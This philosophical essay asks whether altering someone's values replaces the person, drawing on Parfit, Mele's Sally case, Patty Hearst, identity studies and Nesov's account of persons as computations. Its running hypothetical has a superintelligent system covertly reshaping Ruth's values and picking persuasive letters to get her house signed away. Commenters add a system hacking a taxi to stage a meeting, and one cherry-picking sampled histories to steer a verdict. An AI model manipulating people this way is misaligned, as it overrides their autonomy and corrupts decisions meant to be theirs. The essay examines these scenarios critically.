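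Parfit also used a case, adapted from Bernard Williams, in which a surgeon has a row of switches. Each switch replaces a few of the patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. One switch makes little difference, but if the surgeon throws them all, nothing remains of the patient's psychology. If survival depends on psychology and is all or nothing, then one of the switches must end the patient's life, even though the people before and after it differ by only a few memories and traits. Parfit found this hard to believe. He thought that in the middle of the range we could know exactly which psychological connections remained, and there would be no further fact about whether the patient was still there.

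### Kind Sally and the woman who killed George

The psychologists replaced Sweet Sally's values with a killer's, but she kept her memories, her language, her knowledge of the neighbourhood and her low opinion of George, the neighbour she killed.

Matheson's 2013 paper sets out a case that the killer is a different person from kind Sally. John Locke imagined one body with two separate consciousnesses, one active by day and the other by night, and thought they would be two people as distinct as Socrates and Plato. In the television series *Twin Peaks*, a spirit named Bob takes over a man called Leland and uses his body to do monstrous things. Bob is responsible for them, not Leland. Perhaps kind Sally is like Leland, and the woman who killed George has been a monster for her whole short existence. Readers who refuse to blame Sally would then be right about the kind woman, but she no longer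 exists, and they would have no reason to excuse the killer.

De Marco and Cyr name Nomy Arpaly and Manuel Vargas among the philosophers who have raised worries about identity in such cases. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, raised similar objections about switching people and wiping memories when he criticised Mele in his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*. These worries are stronger the more the manipulators erase. If the psychologists had also removed Sally's memories, her friendships and her ability to speak English, few people would say that anything but her body had survived, but in Mele's story they remove much less.

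The comparison with Leland is also loose. Leland remains conscious while Bob uses his body, so two minds are present at once. In Sally's case, the kind Sally is not also conscious while the manipulated Sally stalks George.

Mele answered this worry in 1995 by pointing out that Sally just after the change has far more in common with Sally just before it than the adult Sally has with herself as a toddler. Since the adult and the toddler are the same person, he saw no reason why Sally before the operation and Sally after it couldn't be the same person too. The comparison alone doesn't settle the question, because a chain of small changes links the toddler to the adult, and no such chain links Sally before the operation to Sally after it. But Mele added that the two Sallys may be strongly connected in Parfit's sense, in which case no intermediate steps are needed. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan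 Cuypers have also argued that identity can survive this kind of manipulation.

Whether Mele is right depends on how one counts connections. If Sally has 1,000 direct connections to the day before and her values account for 300 of them, she keeps 700 and survives. Someone who gives each value the weight of three memories will get a different answer, and Parfit's definition doesn't specify how to weight them. Ruth is an easier case. She lost an attachment to one house and gained a devotion to one foundation, so she survives on any ordinary way of counting.

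### Swapping the memories instead

Matheson accepts Mele's reply for the sake of argument and uses it against him. If Sally survives because values make up less than half of her psychology, then someone who keeps only their values doesn't survive. Suppose neuroscientists keep Chuck's murderous values, which he deliberately cultivated, but replace everything else in his mind with memories and beliefs like Sally's. He wakes up and murders a neighbour. Matheson expects most people to hold him responsible.

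Philosophers who think that responsibility depends on a person's history will find it hard to agree. On the psychological account, the man who wakes is new, so he never cultivated those values. They could adopt the biological account, but Matheson has another case against doing so. Surgeons move Chuck's cerebrum, the part of the brain that carries his psychology, into a newly built body. The resulting man, Chuckie, kills a family, as Chuck had planned. He seems as responsible as Chuck would have been, but he is a different animal with no past.

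| Case | What stays the same | Psychological account | Biological account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally after the operation | Body, memories, most beliefs | Same person, if Mele is right | Same person |
| Chuck with Sally's memories | Body, values | Different person | Same person |
| Chuckie | Values, memories, most beliefs | Same person | Different person |

So a historical theory has an odd implication about either Chuck or Chuckie, and Matheson thinks either implication is as hard to accept as Frankfurt's claim that Sally is responsible.

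The argument is weaker against Mele than it first appears. Mele's official condition rules out only a past in which someone bypassed the person's capacities. A man who came into existence this morning has no such past, so he can be responsible at once. Matheson replies that Mele doesn't rely on this condition, because Mele contrasts Chuck with Sally by saying that Chuck developed his values "under his own steam". That may be why readers blame Chuck, but Mele could drop the phrase and keep the condition.

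Matheson's main argument that identity is the wrong thing to look for uses the example of Clive, who does something wrong at 20. At 1,000, Clive is the same person on both accounts, but Matheson finds it preposterous to hold him responsible for what he did at 20. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, likewise argue that being the same person isn't enough to keep someone blameworthy and that blame can diminish over time.

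Matheson suggests that responsibility depends on narrative coherence rather than identity. On his view, people remain responsible for a past action if it fits intelligibly into the life story they implicitly tell about themselves and that story is roughly true. He calls the bearer of responsibility a narrative self and compares it to an office, since one person might be Chancellor and later Prime Minister. Most people are only ever one narrative self, but Sally is one while she is kind and another on the day she kills George. The second self is fully responsible for the killing, and the first isn't responsible for anything the second did.

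Sally's story may not break where Matheson says it does. In Mele's version, she concludes, as a convert would, that she has finally seen the light about morality, which she now regards as something made by and for weaklings. If her own account decides the matter, her life seems to be a single story about a woman who used to be soft.

Matheson's 2023 paper complicates this position with the case of Tracy. At 25, she wants revenge on George, who has beaten her to a job. She builds a machine that will give her an irresistible desire to kill him fifty years later, then erases her memory of building it. She grows kind, falls in love with George and marries him. When she is 75, the machine switches on and she kills him. Matheson says that the younger and older Tracy are numerically identical but "practically distinct", and that the older one isn't fully responsible. He also thinks she is more responsible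 than Tony, a man with the same character whom strangers manipulated in the same way, because she still has a duty to make amends for what she set in motion. This difference would be hard to explain if numerical identity had no bearing on responsibility.

### What an absent Ruth would explain

Nesov argues that the signature isn't Ruth's decision because the old Ruth is absent. Matheson separates two questions that this argument treats as one: whether a decision belongs to the person making it at the time, and whether someone at another time is related to it in the right way to answer for it. A change of narrative self affects only the second. On Matheson's account, the narrative self at the table owns the decision made at breakfast. The old Ruth's absence would explain only why she shouldn't have to answer for the signature if she ever came back.

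Nesov may be content with that, since his first claim is that decisions stay with the people who make them. But he also needs a way to tell whether Ruth is absent that doesn't depend on whose decision it was. Numerical identity would provide one, and by that test she is present. She might be absent by the test of narrative coherence, but applying it means asking which actions fit her story as hers, which is very close to asking which actions she owns. A list of her values before and after the night would be more independent, because someone could draw it up without any view about ownership. It would show how much of Ruth had changed, but Nesov would still have to say how much change amounts to her absence, and why changes in values count for more than changes in memory.

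Taking the replacement literally also has an awkward legal result. The house belongs to Ruth, so if the woman at breakfast is somebody else, she has no right to give it away, and the foundation gets nothing from her signature. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* makes a similar point about Phineas, whose accident turned him from kind to cruel. No bank clerk would refuse to let him withdraw money on the grounds that he wasn't Phineas.

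### Converts and new parents

A motorcycle enthusiast has a daughter, and within a month he has sold his motorcycle and thinks mainly about her sleep. He still owes the bank for the motorcycle, even though his friends say he is a different person. If a large enough change of values replaced one person with another, some new parents and religious converts would no longer have their earlier debts or marriages.

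A defender of replacement can answer that a convert's new values often grow out of the old ones. For example, someone who has always hated cruelty hears a sermon about mercy, and that hatred helps cause their new faith. Parfit's direct connections include causal links of this kind, so the convert keeps more of them than Sally, whose kindness played no part in producing her appetite for killing. This answer works better for converts who reason their way into a religion than for people who say the change simply happened to them, or for parents whose feelings change within days of a birth.

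The surgeon's switches are a bigger problem for the psychological account. Suppose the system had changed one of Ruth's values each night for forty nights. Each morning she would be strongly connected to who she was the night before, so on this account she would survive all forty changes. If the system made the same changes in a single night, and they were enough to break the chain, she would cease to exist. The system could therefore avoid the charge of replacing her by spreading the changes out, even though she would end up with the same values either way.

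Parfit's own response was to set aside the question of identity. In *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007), he argues that identity can be indeterminate while the underlying connections keep the importance people usually attach to survival. These connections come in degrees, so Ruth could be largely present after her bad night, and Sally less so. That makes Nesov's claim more plausible, but a woman who is largely present probably also largely made the decision to sign, and "no longer present" understates her part in it.

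### When the old values return

In the fuller version of Mele's story, Sally gets her old values back the day after the killing. If the first operation had replaced her, then either the original Sally stopped existing for a day and started again, or the second operation produced a third woman who closely resembles the first. Perhaps a thing can have such a gap in its existence. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it a week later, the owner gets the same watch back. But the parts don't form a different watch during that week, whereas a different woman would have had Sally's body during the gap.

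The Sally who returns also remembers the killing, and presumably her plan and how sensible it seemed. Locke tied personal identity closely to memory, so on his view she would be strongly connected to the killer. Matheson would say that she is a different narrative self and that nobody should blame her. His view explains rather well why people recoil from punishing her, but so does a historical theory, on which the killing was never properly hers.

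Suppose Ruth's niece learns what the system did and pays a neuroscientist to restore her aunt's attachment to the house. If the woman who signed is a new person, the treatment ends an innocent woman's life to bring Ruth back, and she would have good reason to resist it. Most people would call the treatment a cure. They might be less sure if she had lived with her new values for twenty years and made friends through the foundation, but even then few would call it murder, and they would probably worry instead about forcing a change on her.

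Phineas Gage, the railway worker behind the story of Phineas, may be a real example of partial return. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and people who knew him said afterwards that he was "no longer Gage". The BPS Research Digest describes a more recent reassessment, largely by the historian Malcolm Macmillan, in which Gage made an impressive psychological and social recovery. It only makes sense to say that Gage recovered if he was still the person who had the accident.

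### Patty Hearst and Tania

In February 1974 a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped Patricia Hearst, a 19-year-old student and newspaper heiress, from her flat in California. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks. In April she announced on tape that she had joined them and taken the name Tania. Twelve days later she carried a gun in a bank robbery in San Francisco. Police arrested her in September 1975. At her trial in 1976 her lawyers argued that she had acted out of fear after coercive persuasion, but the jury convicted her. President Carter commuted her sentence in 1979 and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

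In 1978 the legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed a defence for people in her position. Existing defences fitted them badly, because a brainwashed defendant may know what she is doing, want to do it and face no threat at the time, so she needn't be insane or under duress in the usual sense. Delgado argued that her guilty mind is nevertheless not really her own and belongs more properly to the captors who instilled it.

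Joshua Dressler replied to Delgado in 1979 that this defence would push criminal law towards determinism. The law holds people responsible for what they choose, although they didn't choose everything that shaped them. If a court excuses Hearst because of where her beliefs came from, it will struggle to explain why it convicts a man whose beliefs came from a violent childhood. Delgado could reply that Hearst's captivity and her captors' purposes make her case different, much as compatibilists who take the soft line do about Sally. Pereboom later turned Dressler's worry into an argument, but he welcomes the conclusion.

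Neither side's argument depends on Hearst having become a different person. Delgado's proposal is about who owns a state of mind, and it would make little sense if Tania were a separate person with a guilty mind of her own. If Tania had replaced Patricia, Hearst's lawyers would have had a much simpler defence, that Tania robbed the bank and the court was trying someone else. That defence would rest on what Noonan, in *Personal Identity and Morality*, describes as a seemingly fundamental platitude of moral thought, that only the doer of a deed deserves punishment for it.

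The facts don't support the story that one person replaced another. After her arrest Hearst gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", and by the trial she had turned against the group. Nobody could name the day Tania left and Patricia came back. It is also uncertain whether her values ever changed as Sally's did. The prosecution said she had joined willingly, while she said she had obeyed to stay alive. On either account she was the same person throughout, and the jury had to decide how free she had been.

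### What people mean by a different person

Psychologists have tested which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. In the first experiment in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Different groups read that he was unchanged, could no longer recognise objects, or had lost his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. They then rated whether the patient "is still Jim", from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

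In another of their experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each altered a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Pills that altered moral traits averaged 61%, compared with 39% for memories and 40% for desires and preferences. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20%. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The essential moral self*, records one successful replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?* describes a related study of dementia, in which people who knew the patients answered questions such as whether the patient now seemed like a stranger. Patients seemed to lose their identity mainly because of moral decline, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

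These results seem to support the view that the psychologists replaced Sally, since she kept the part of her mind that people think matters less. They are less clear about Ruth, because her new wish to give away her house might count as generosity or as a change in how she feels about her property. When 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years, they thought that becoming generous would alter his true self by 61% and that coming to hate throwing things out would alter it by 37%.

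Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, showed that the direction of a change, as well as its size, affects whether people think someone has survived it. He gave 140 people a story in which Phineas goes from extremely kind to extremely cruel, or the reverse. They then rated their agreement on a scale from 1 for Art, who thinks Phineas has survived, to 7 for Bart, who thinks he has died and someone else exists in his place. The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* describes the result for cruel Phineas as about the midpoint, but the midpoint is 4, so on average people leaned towards saying that he had survived.

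Tobia found the same pattern with Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land. The Russian signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Because he regards his ideals as essential to him, he also makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he later asks. People were more inclined to call the older man a different person when a young socialist later asked to keep his land (3.63) than when a young anti-socialist later wanted to give his away (2.85).

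Schwenkler and colleagues suspected that people were saying "different person" in the sense they might use for the friend back from abroad. They repeated Tobia's experiment and found nearly the same difference between the two versions. But they also asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Of those who gave a sensible answer, 92% said one when Phineas became cruel and 93% said one when he became kind. They then gave another group the story about Jim, reworded so that it didn't imply the patient had existed before the operation.

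| Jim after the operation | "Still Jim", Strohminger and Nichols (7 = strongest disagreement) | "Still Jim", Schwenkler and colleagues | Counted one person, Schwenkler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

Jim's loss of conscience made participants less willing to say he was still Jim, but no more willing to count two people. A defender of replacement might say that they were only counting bodies, as most of us do when we count people. The experiment can't rule that out. But then the defender can't use the "still Jim" answers as evidence for two people either, because the same participants gave both answers.

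If these judgements are about character, Tobia's finding makes it harder still to use them to say when a manipulated person has gone. He notes that if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, people's reactions to such stories are poor evidence about identity. Even if they agree on every fact about what the system did to Ruth that night, her niece, who was expecting to spend the summer in the back bedroom, may think that her aunt has disappeared, while a trustee of the foundation may think that Ruth has at last become the person she really was.

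## The person as a pattern of possible decisions

Nesov thinks of a person as an abstract computation, more like a program than an animal or a chain of memories. Ruth is present in her body only while it carries out that computation faithfully, so she can be "no longer present" without having died in the night or stopped acting.

If damp gets into a till that runs a program for adding prices, and the till displays 9 for 3 plus 4, the program's answer is still 7, but the till is no longer running the program correctly.

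In a comment under *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Nesov describes an agent in the same way, as a computation that covers what it would do in response to every observation it may make. For Ruth, this computation is her policy *f*. After the system's work overnight, her brain carries out a different policy, *g*, and the signature shows only what *g* does. On an ordinary morning, *f* still gives "keep". So the system stopped Ruth's decision from reaching the paper, but it didn't change the decision.

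A faithful body has to match the person's decisions across many inputs, because a single match can be a coincidence. A cash register stuck on 7 gives the right answer to 3 plus 4 but the wrong answer to most other sums. Suppose Ruth had fallen on the stairs the day before, and the fall would have led her to sign that morning even if her brain had not been altered. The altered brain would also sign, but it would have signed without the fall, so it would match her decision only by chance.

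One commenter asked Nesov whether the missing "you" could reappear if the superintelligence vanished. On this reading, it could. If Ruth's niece pays to have the old attachment restored, the body computes *f* again and Ruth is present again. She didn't stop existing during the week she was absent, because on this reading she is a program, and a program still exists when no machine is running it.

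If a person is like a program, Ruth can also be partly present. The woman at breakfast takes her tea as Ruth would, remembers the niece's birthday and gives up on the same crossword clues. Her decisions differ from those *f* would give only when the house or the foundation comes up. It is reasonable to say that Ruth is absent from this decision, though it would be misleading to say that she has gone.

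### What may reach her

This depends on what counts as an input. If the night of tampering counted as one, the brain at breakfast would still be computing *f* faithfully. Nesov needs a reason not to count it, and in his 2024 comments he names membranes, updatelessness and coherence of volition as the concepts he would use.

A membrane is a limit on what may come into contact with a person. It allows inputs that leave her able to remain herself, and it also restricts what information about her anyone may use to choose those inputs.

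Other writers on LessWrong have tried to define such limits mathematically. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside of a system and the outside, such that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Ruth's senses are a rough example. Information that reaches the inside without passing through the blanket has pierced the membrane. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundaries of living things similarly but only approximately, which seems wise because heat and medicine can pass through skin.

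By this measure, the system pierced Ruth's membrane when it changed her brain overnight without going through her eyes or ears. Its letters didn't pierce the membrane, because she read them. A surgeon who removes a tumour also pierces the patient's membrane, and the patient is grateful. Piercing is therefore at best a rough guide to harm, and the post that proposes the measure claims only that it covers a good part of bare minimum safety.

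Nesov's version could also exclude the letters, because it restricts the use of information about Ruth. The membrane might allow any of the letters but forbid using a detailed model of her to choose one. But a friend of thirty years also uses what she knows about Ruth to choose her words, and Nesov doesn't say how much knowledge is too much. If he drew the membrane to keep out whatever leads to decisions that aren't Ruth's own, his second claim would again be true by definition. To avoid this, he needs a membrane that someone could draw without first knowing which decisions are hers.

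Updatelessness means judging what to do by considering every situation one might be in, not only the one that seems to have occurred. Suppose Ruth considers all ten of the system's possible letters before any arrive. She sees that she would sign after reading three of them, and that anyone who wants her signature need only find one of the three. She might then resolve to sign nothing until she has heard the opposite case from somebody she chose herself. Once she has the fifth letter in her hand, it is too late to reason like this, because the letter just seems convincing. Nesov accepts that nobody will describe the possible situations precisely. He includes situations that may turn out to be impossible, such as having a proof of what one will do and then defying it.

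A person's volition is coherent on a question if almost any honest reflection on it would lead to the same decision. Ruth's volition about the house is coherent if she would decide to keep it after almost any year of honest thought, but not if her decision depends on which cousin she happens to visit. Nesov hopes that many paths of reflection will agree, or at least fall into clusters within which they agree.

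### All the lives Ruth could lead

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov turns these ideas into a procedure. His posts respond to a worry he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, that people might have nothing left to do if machines did everything better. Nesov wants to show that people would still be needed to make their own decisions.

He first has to deal with a difference between people and programs. A program's code settles what it will do with each input, but the same woman can become a very different person depending on whom she marries and what she reads. A single life therefore can't show what Ruth, as opposed to her circumstances, would decide. Nesov's procedure goes roughly as follows:

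1. Collect every history Ruth's life could have, in as much detail as necessary, under every possible influence.
2. Drop the histories in which something rewrites her.
3. Let the versions of Ruth living in the remaining histories settle most of the open questions, including which histories are legitimate, what options should be available in them, and how to combine their results.
4. Combine what they decide into a verdict.

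Each history's ending depends on what happens in it, but the whole collection of histories depends only on Ruth. The system can't change the collection by sending her the fifth letter, because the collection already includes the histories in which she receives that letter.

Some of the legitimate histories might have no superintelligent AI and no "supercompetent swindlers". In others, Ruth might gradually get better at thinking, with harmless tools that she is free to refuse. Nesov suggests that what happens across such histories could serve as the ground truth about which decisions are legitimately hers. He thinks this would be much more reliable than asking her what she wants while a superintelligence is talking to her.

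He expects the third step to produce "some sort of fixpoint", a collection of histories that the versions of Ruth inside it would accept as the right collection. He leaves the details open.

### Five histories and a persuader

Five histories show how much depends on the details. Felix, who appears in two of them, can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

| History | What happens | Ruth's decision |
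|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her niece moves into the back bedroom | Keeps the house |
| 2 | She borrows money and mends the roof | Keeps the house |
| 3 | She falls on the stairs and spends a winter thinking | Signs |
| 4 | Felix sits next to her at a lunch and doesn't mention that the foundation pays him | Signs |
| 5 | She knows Felix's reputation and asks him to make the foundation's case | Signs |

If every history counts, signing wins by 3 to 2. If meeting Felix disqualifies a history, keeping the house wins by 2 to 1. If only a hidden persuader disqualifies a history, history 4 is excluded but history 5 counts, and the result is a tie. Ruth is the same in all three cases, so which option counts as her decision depends on the rule about legitimacy.

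It isn't even clear what counts as one history. Suppose we leave out Felix and divide history 3 according to whether Ruth fell on a Monday, a Tuesday or a Wednesday. Then signing wins by 3 to 2. To prevent this, we have to give each history a weight that is shared among its parts when the history is divided. Probabilities would do this, but Nesov doesn't say which probabilities to use. If they are the chances in the actual world, and that world is full of superintelligent machines, the histories without such machines will hardly count.

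It also matters when the histories begin. If they start at Ruth's birth, in many of them she never owned this house. If they start the day before the system's first letter, in all of them she has the attachment that the system later removed, along with any effects of decades of advertising and family pressure.

### Why a superintelligence can't supply the answer

Nesov concludes that a superintelligence can't make Ruth's decisions for her, however capable it is. If it intervenes in a hypothetical history to push her towards signing, that history is no longer legitimate. If it gives an answer without consulting how Ruth would decide, the answer isn't Ruth's. It may help her within a history where she asks for help, but in some histories there is no superintelligence to ask. So Ruth has to make the substantive decisions "the hard way", as Nesov puts it.

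The system could still find out what Ruth would decide, perhaps by working through her possible histories much as it worked out in March that she would sign in June. Nesov allows that it might not need the exact details of how she thinks, just as a language model can understand computers without knowing exactly how they work. But this makes "the hard way" sound too strong, because a friend who knows Ruth well can be right about what she would decide without working through any of her possible lives. This part of Nesov's argument returns to the earlier point that predicting a decision isn't the same as making it.

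A commenter on the 2024 post thought Nesov's idea of help was too narrow. A superintelligence that wanted to help someone choose a spouse might hack a suitable stranger's self-driving taxi to make it bump into the person's car when both people were looking for someone new. The commenter compared this to seating two friends next to each other at a dinner party, which most people would call helping. Nesov can agree, since he says a superintelligence can help instrumentally. In this example it arranges the meeting, and the two people still have to decide whether they like each other.

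A more serious problem is that nobody can examine every history, so somebody has to choose a sample. Suppose Ruth keeps the house in 5,200 of 10,000 legitimate histories and signs in the rest. If a system that wants her signature may choose which 100 histories to examine, it can easily pick 100 in which she signs. It would then control the verdict about her hypothetical decisions, just as it controlled her actual decision by picking a letter. Nesov would want Ruth to choose the histories as well, so it matters whether she can do so without circularity.

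### Asking Ruth which versions of Ruth to ask

Nesov wants us to consult Ruth to find out which histories leave her intact, but we have to consult those same histories to find out what she would legitimately decide.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a similar problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some ideal process of reflection. The theory is meant to allow for mistakes. For example, a man may care about his puppy's happiness without knowing that the puppy is an unconscious robot. But a head injury or brainwashing can also change what someone values, so defenders of the theory need to explain which processes are ideal. Carlsmith considers choosing the process without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would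 have after reflection. Nesov could choose Ruth's legitimate histories in any of these ways.

A rule that doesn't depend on Ruth's attitudes might exclude every history that contains a superintelligence. This has an advantage for Nesov, because we can check whether a history contains one without knowing whose decisions are whose. But the rule would exclude histories in which a superintelligence only corrects Ruth's arithmetic, and allow histories in which she joins an ordinary human cult.

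More ambitious rules raise harder questions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too regards this as brainwashing, though after reading it he would say it had shown him a better way to live. Giving someone all the relevant facts doesn't settle which description is right, and it may turn him into something his present self can't recognise. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with flowing nanoscale mirrors and can't explain why to the original Carlsmith.

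Choosing by Ruth's actual attitudes keeps the standard closer to her. But she may never have thought about which influences she would accept, or her attitudes may conflict. She may also be wrong about which to accept, since some people would approve a history in which they stop learning at thirty and permanently keep whatever they believe at that point.

Nesov mostly relies on the attitudes of the versions of Ruth inside the histories, which makes the circularity hardest to avoid. The best reply to it comes from an older proposal that Nesov hopes his own can replace. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond,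 but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would want after changes like learning where the diamond is, though most of the changes are much larger.

Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation done as people would wish it done, so he faces a circle like Nesov's. He answers that we can't ask the questions in a circular order, but we can repeat them until the answers stop changing. Asking what a wiser Ruth would mean by "wise" requires some idea of what would make her wiser, so we can start by asking what Ruth would mean by it if she knew a few more facts, then put the question to that slightly better informed Ruth, and so on. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self.

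This largely answers the charge of circularity, provided that the starting point comes from outside the circle. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recommends the same method, with small steps "each of which ratifies the next", and Carlsmith calls it reasonable. The commenter adds that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and each way of improving her will favour some of them.

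Small steps don't protect Ruth if someone else is choosing them. If the system sent her one honest article a month for thirty years, each version of Ruth might approve of the next, and she would still end up where the system wanted. The method works better for histories in which nobody is steering her, so Nesov needs to start with those.

### More than one stable answer

Even from a harmless starting point, the process may have several end points. In the example, the Ruth in each of the five histories could judge which histories should count. The two who kept the house would distrust anyone who has met Felix. The two whom Felix persuaded would think that those who kept the house never considered the question properly. The Ruth who fell on the stairs would count all five.

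| Ruth in | Accepts histories 1 and 2 | Accepts history 3 | Accepts histories 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| History 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Histories 4 and 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a history counts if more than half of the versions of Ruth in the counted histories accept it. A collection of histories is then stable if every history inside it meets this condition and no history outside it does. Three collections are stable in this sense.

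| Histories counted | Support for 1 and 2 | Support for 4 and 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Keep, by 2 to 1 |
| All five | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Sign, by 3 to 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Sign, by 3 to 0 |

In each case the people inside the collection approve of it, and nobody has broken any rule. Carlsmith makes the general point that "self-ratification is too cheap." A process that turned him into a paperclip maximiser could also convince him that he now saw more clearly.

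The end point depends on where the process begins. If it begins with only the histories that have no master persuader, it stays there and Ruth keeps the house, but if it begins with all five, it stays with all five and she signs. Yudkowsky thought something like this might happen for humanity as a whole, though he also allowed that every reasonable starting point might lead to much the same place. If several end points were each best by their own standards, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as all of them were good places to live. That response is harder to accept in Ruth's case, because the end point determines whether she keeps her house.

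Carlsmith's most helpful reply is that people can tolerate much indeterminacy. His possible idealised selves may disagree about many things, but almost none of them wants to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Likewise, Ruth may sign in some stable collections and not in others, but there may be none in which she gives the house to a foundation she knows to be fraudulent. If so, the construction rules out that decision even though it doesn't settle whether she would sign.

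Yudkowsky builds caution of this sort into his proposal. He measures an extrapolated wish's spread (how unpredictable it is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now). All three should weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a warning, and if the extrapolation finds nothing coherent, the AI shouldn't force an answer. For Ruth, this favours leaving the house alone, because she can still sign next year but probably can't get the house back once she has signed.

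The length of a history also matters, and Nesov sets no limit on it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. After a thousand years of reflection, Ruth's concerns might be as far from her present ones as the scientist's are from the hunter-gatherer's. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *CEV* argues that agreement between people gets harder to find the further one extrapolates, and the same could be true of one person's different histories. For a question about a house, a year or two of ordinary reflection seems more relevant than a millennium.

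Nesov's second claim, that Ruth is absent from the decision at breakfast, can still hold without a unique verdict on what she would have decided after reflection. He has to show only that the brain at the table no longer responds to questions about the house as hers would have. This requires a rough account of which influences count as inputs, and direct surgery on someone's values while she sleeps fails to count about as clearly as anything could. The account helps much less with the weeks of reading, when her brain went on computing *f*.

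### What the hypothetical lives are to her

Suppose the procedure does give a single answer, and legitimate Ruth keeps the house. The actual Ruth has signed it away and is packing. It isn't obvious why she or anyone else should care what happens in lives nobody has led.

Carlsmith denies that such answers have any authority of their own. A friend of his was upset that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can simply reject that self. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you", he writes, because what you would become under certain conditions is one more fact, and you still have to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith prefers to treat hypothetical selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself, not much cleverer than he is, who can travel anywhere and watch how different choices turn out,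 and he trusts the ghost's point of view a lot.

Yudkowsky agrees that an extrapolated volition has no moral authority, and says he wouldn't be obliged to change his mind if it differed from his view. He cares about it because it draws on whatever makes people care about anything, including their own arguments about what matters. If Ruth thinks that promises to the dead are sacred, the procedure takes that conviction into account.

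Yudkowsky also warns people against using the idea on each other. He thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too keen on running other people's lives for their own good. A nephew who claimed to know what legitimate Ruth would want could do a lot of harm.

The hypothetical lives are most useful when somebody has to act on Ruth's behalf and her present wishes are in doubt. If the niece discovers what the system did, she can ask what her aunt would have done otherwise. A superintelligence that wanted to respect Ruth would need to ask the same question before sending her anything. The answer would give either of them evidence about Ruth, but they wouldn't necessarily have to follow it.

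Nesov goes further. He can imagine people existing mainly as hypothetical lives inside a superintelligence's imagination, shaping the world from there through their decisions and perhaps asking for bodies later. He concedes that this may be "too unapologetically transhumanist" for most readers. He also suspects that the idea seems arbitrary to people, like a city-sized cheesecake, which a superintelligence could make but has no evident motive to make. He shows at most that such a world could respect people's decisions, and gives no reason to expect that it would.

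If the hypothetical lives are detailed enough, the people in them may be as real as anyone. Yudkowsky worried about this in 2004 and hoped that an AI could make good enough predictions without creating conscious simulations. Nesov seems to welcome the possibility. But if these people are real, the system can't work through history 4 without putting somebody through that lunch with Felix, and each of its five versions of Ruth would be a woman with some claim to decide about her own life.

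The woman at breakfast has a claim too. She has her own policy, *g*, and one could collect all the lives that might follow from that morning. In most of them she probably signs and still believes she was right to. Signing would then be her legitimate decision under Nesov's procedure, just as keeping the house was Ruth's. The procedure doesn't determine which of the two collections should be used to decide what happens to the house. The niece would need a different kind of argument for that, for instance that the house belonged to the earlier Ruth and that nobody should profit from tampering with her mind.
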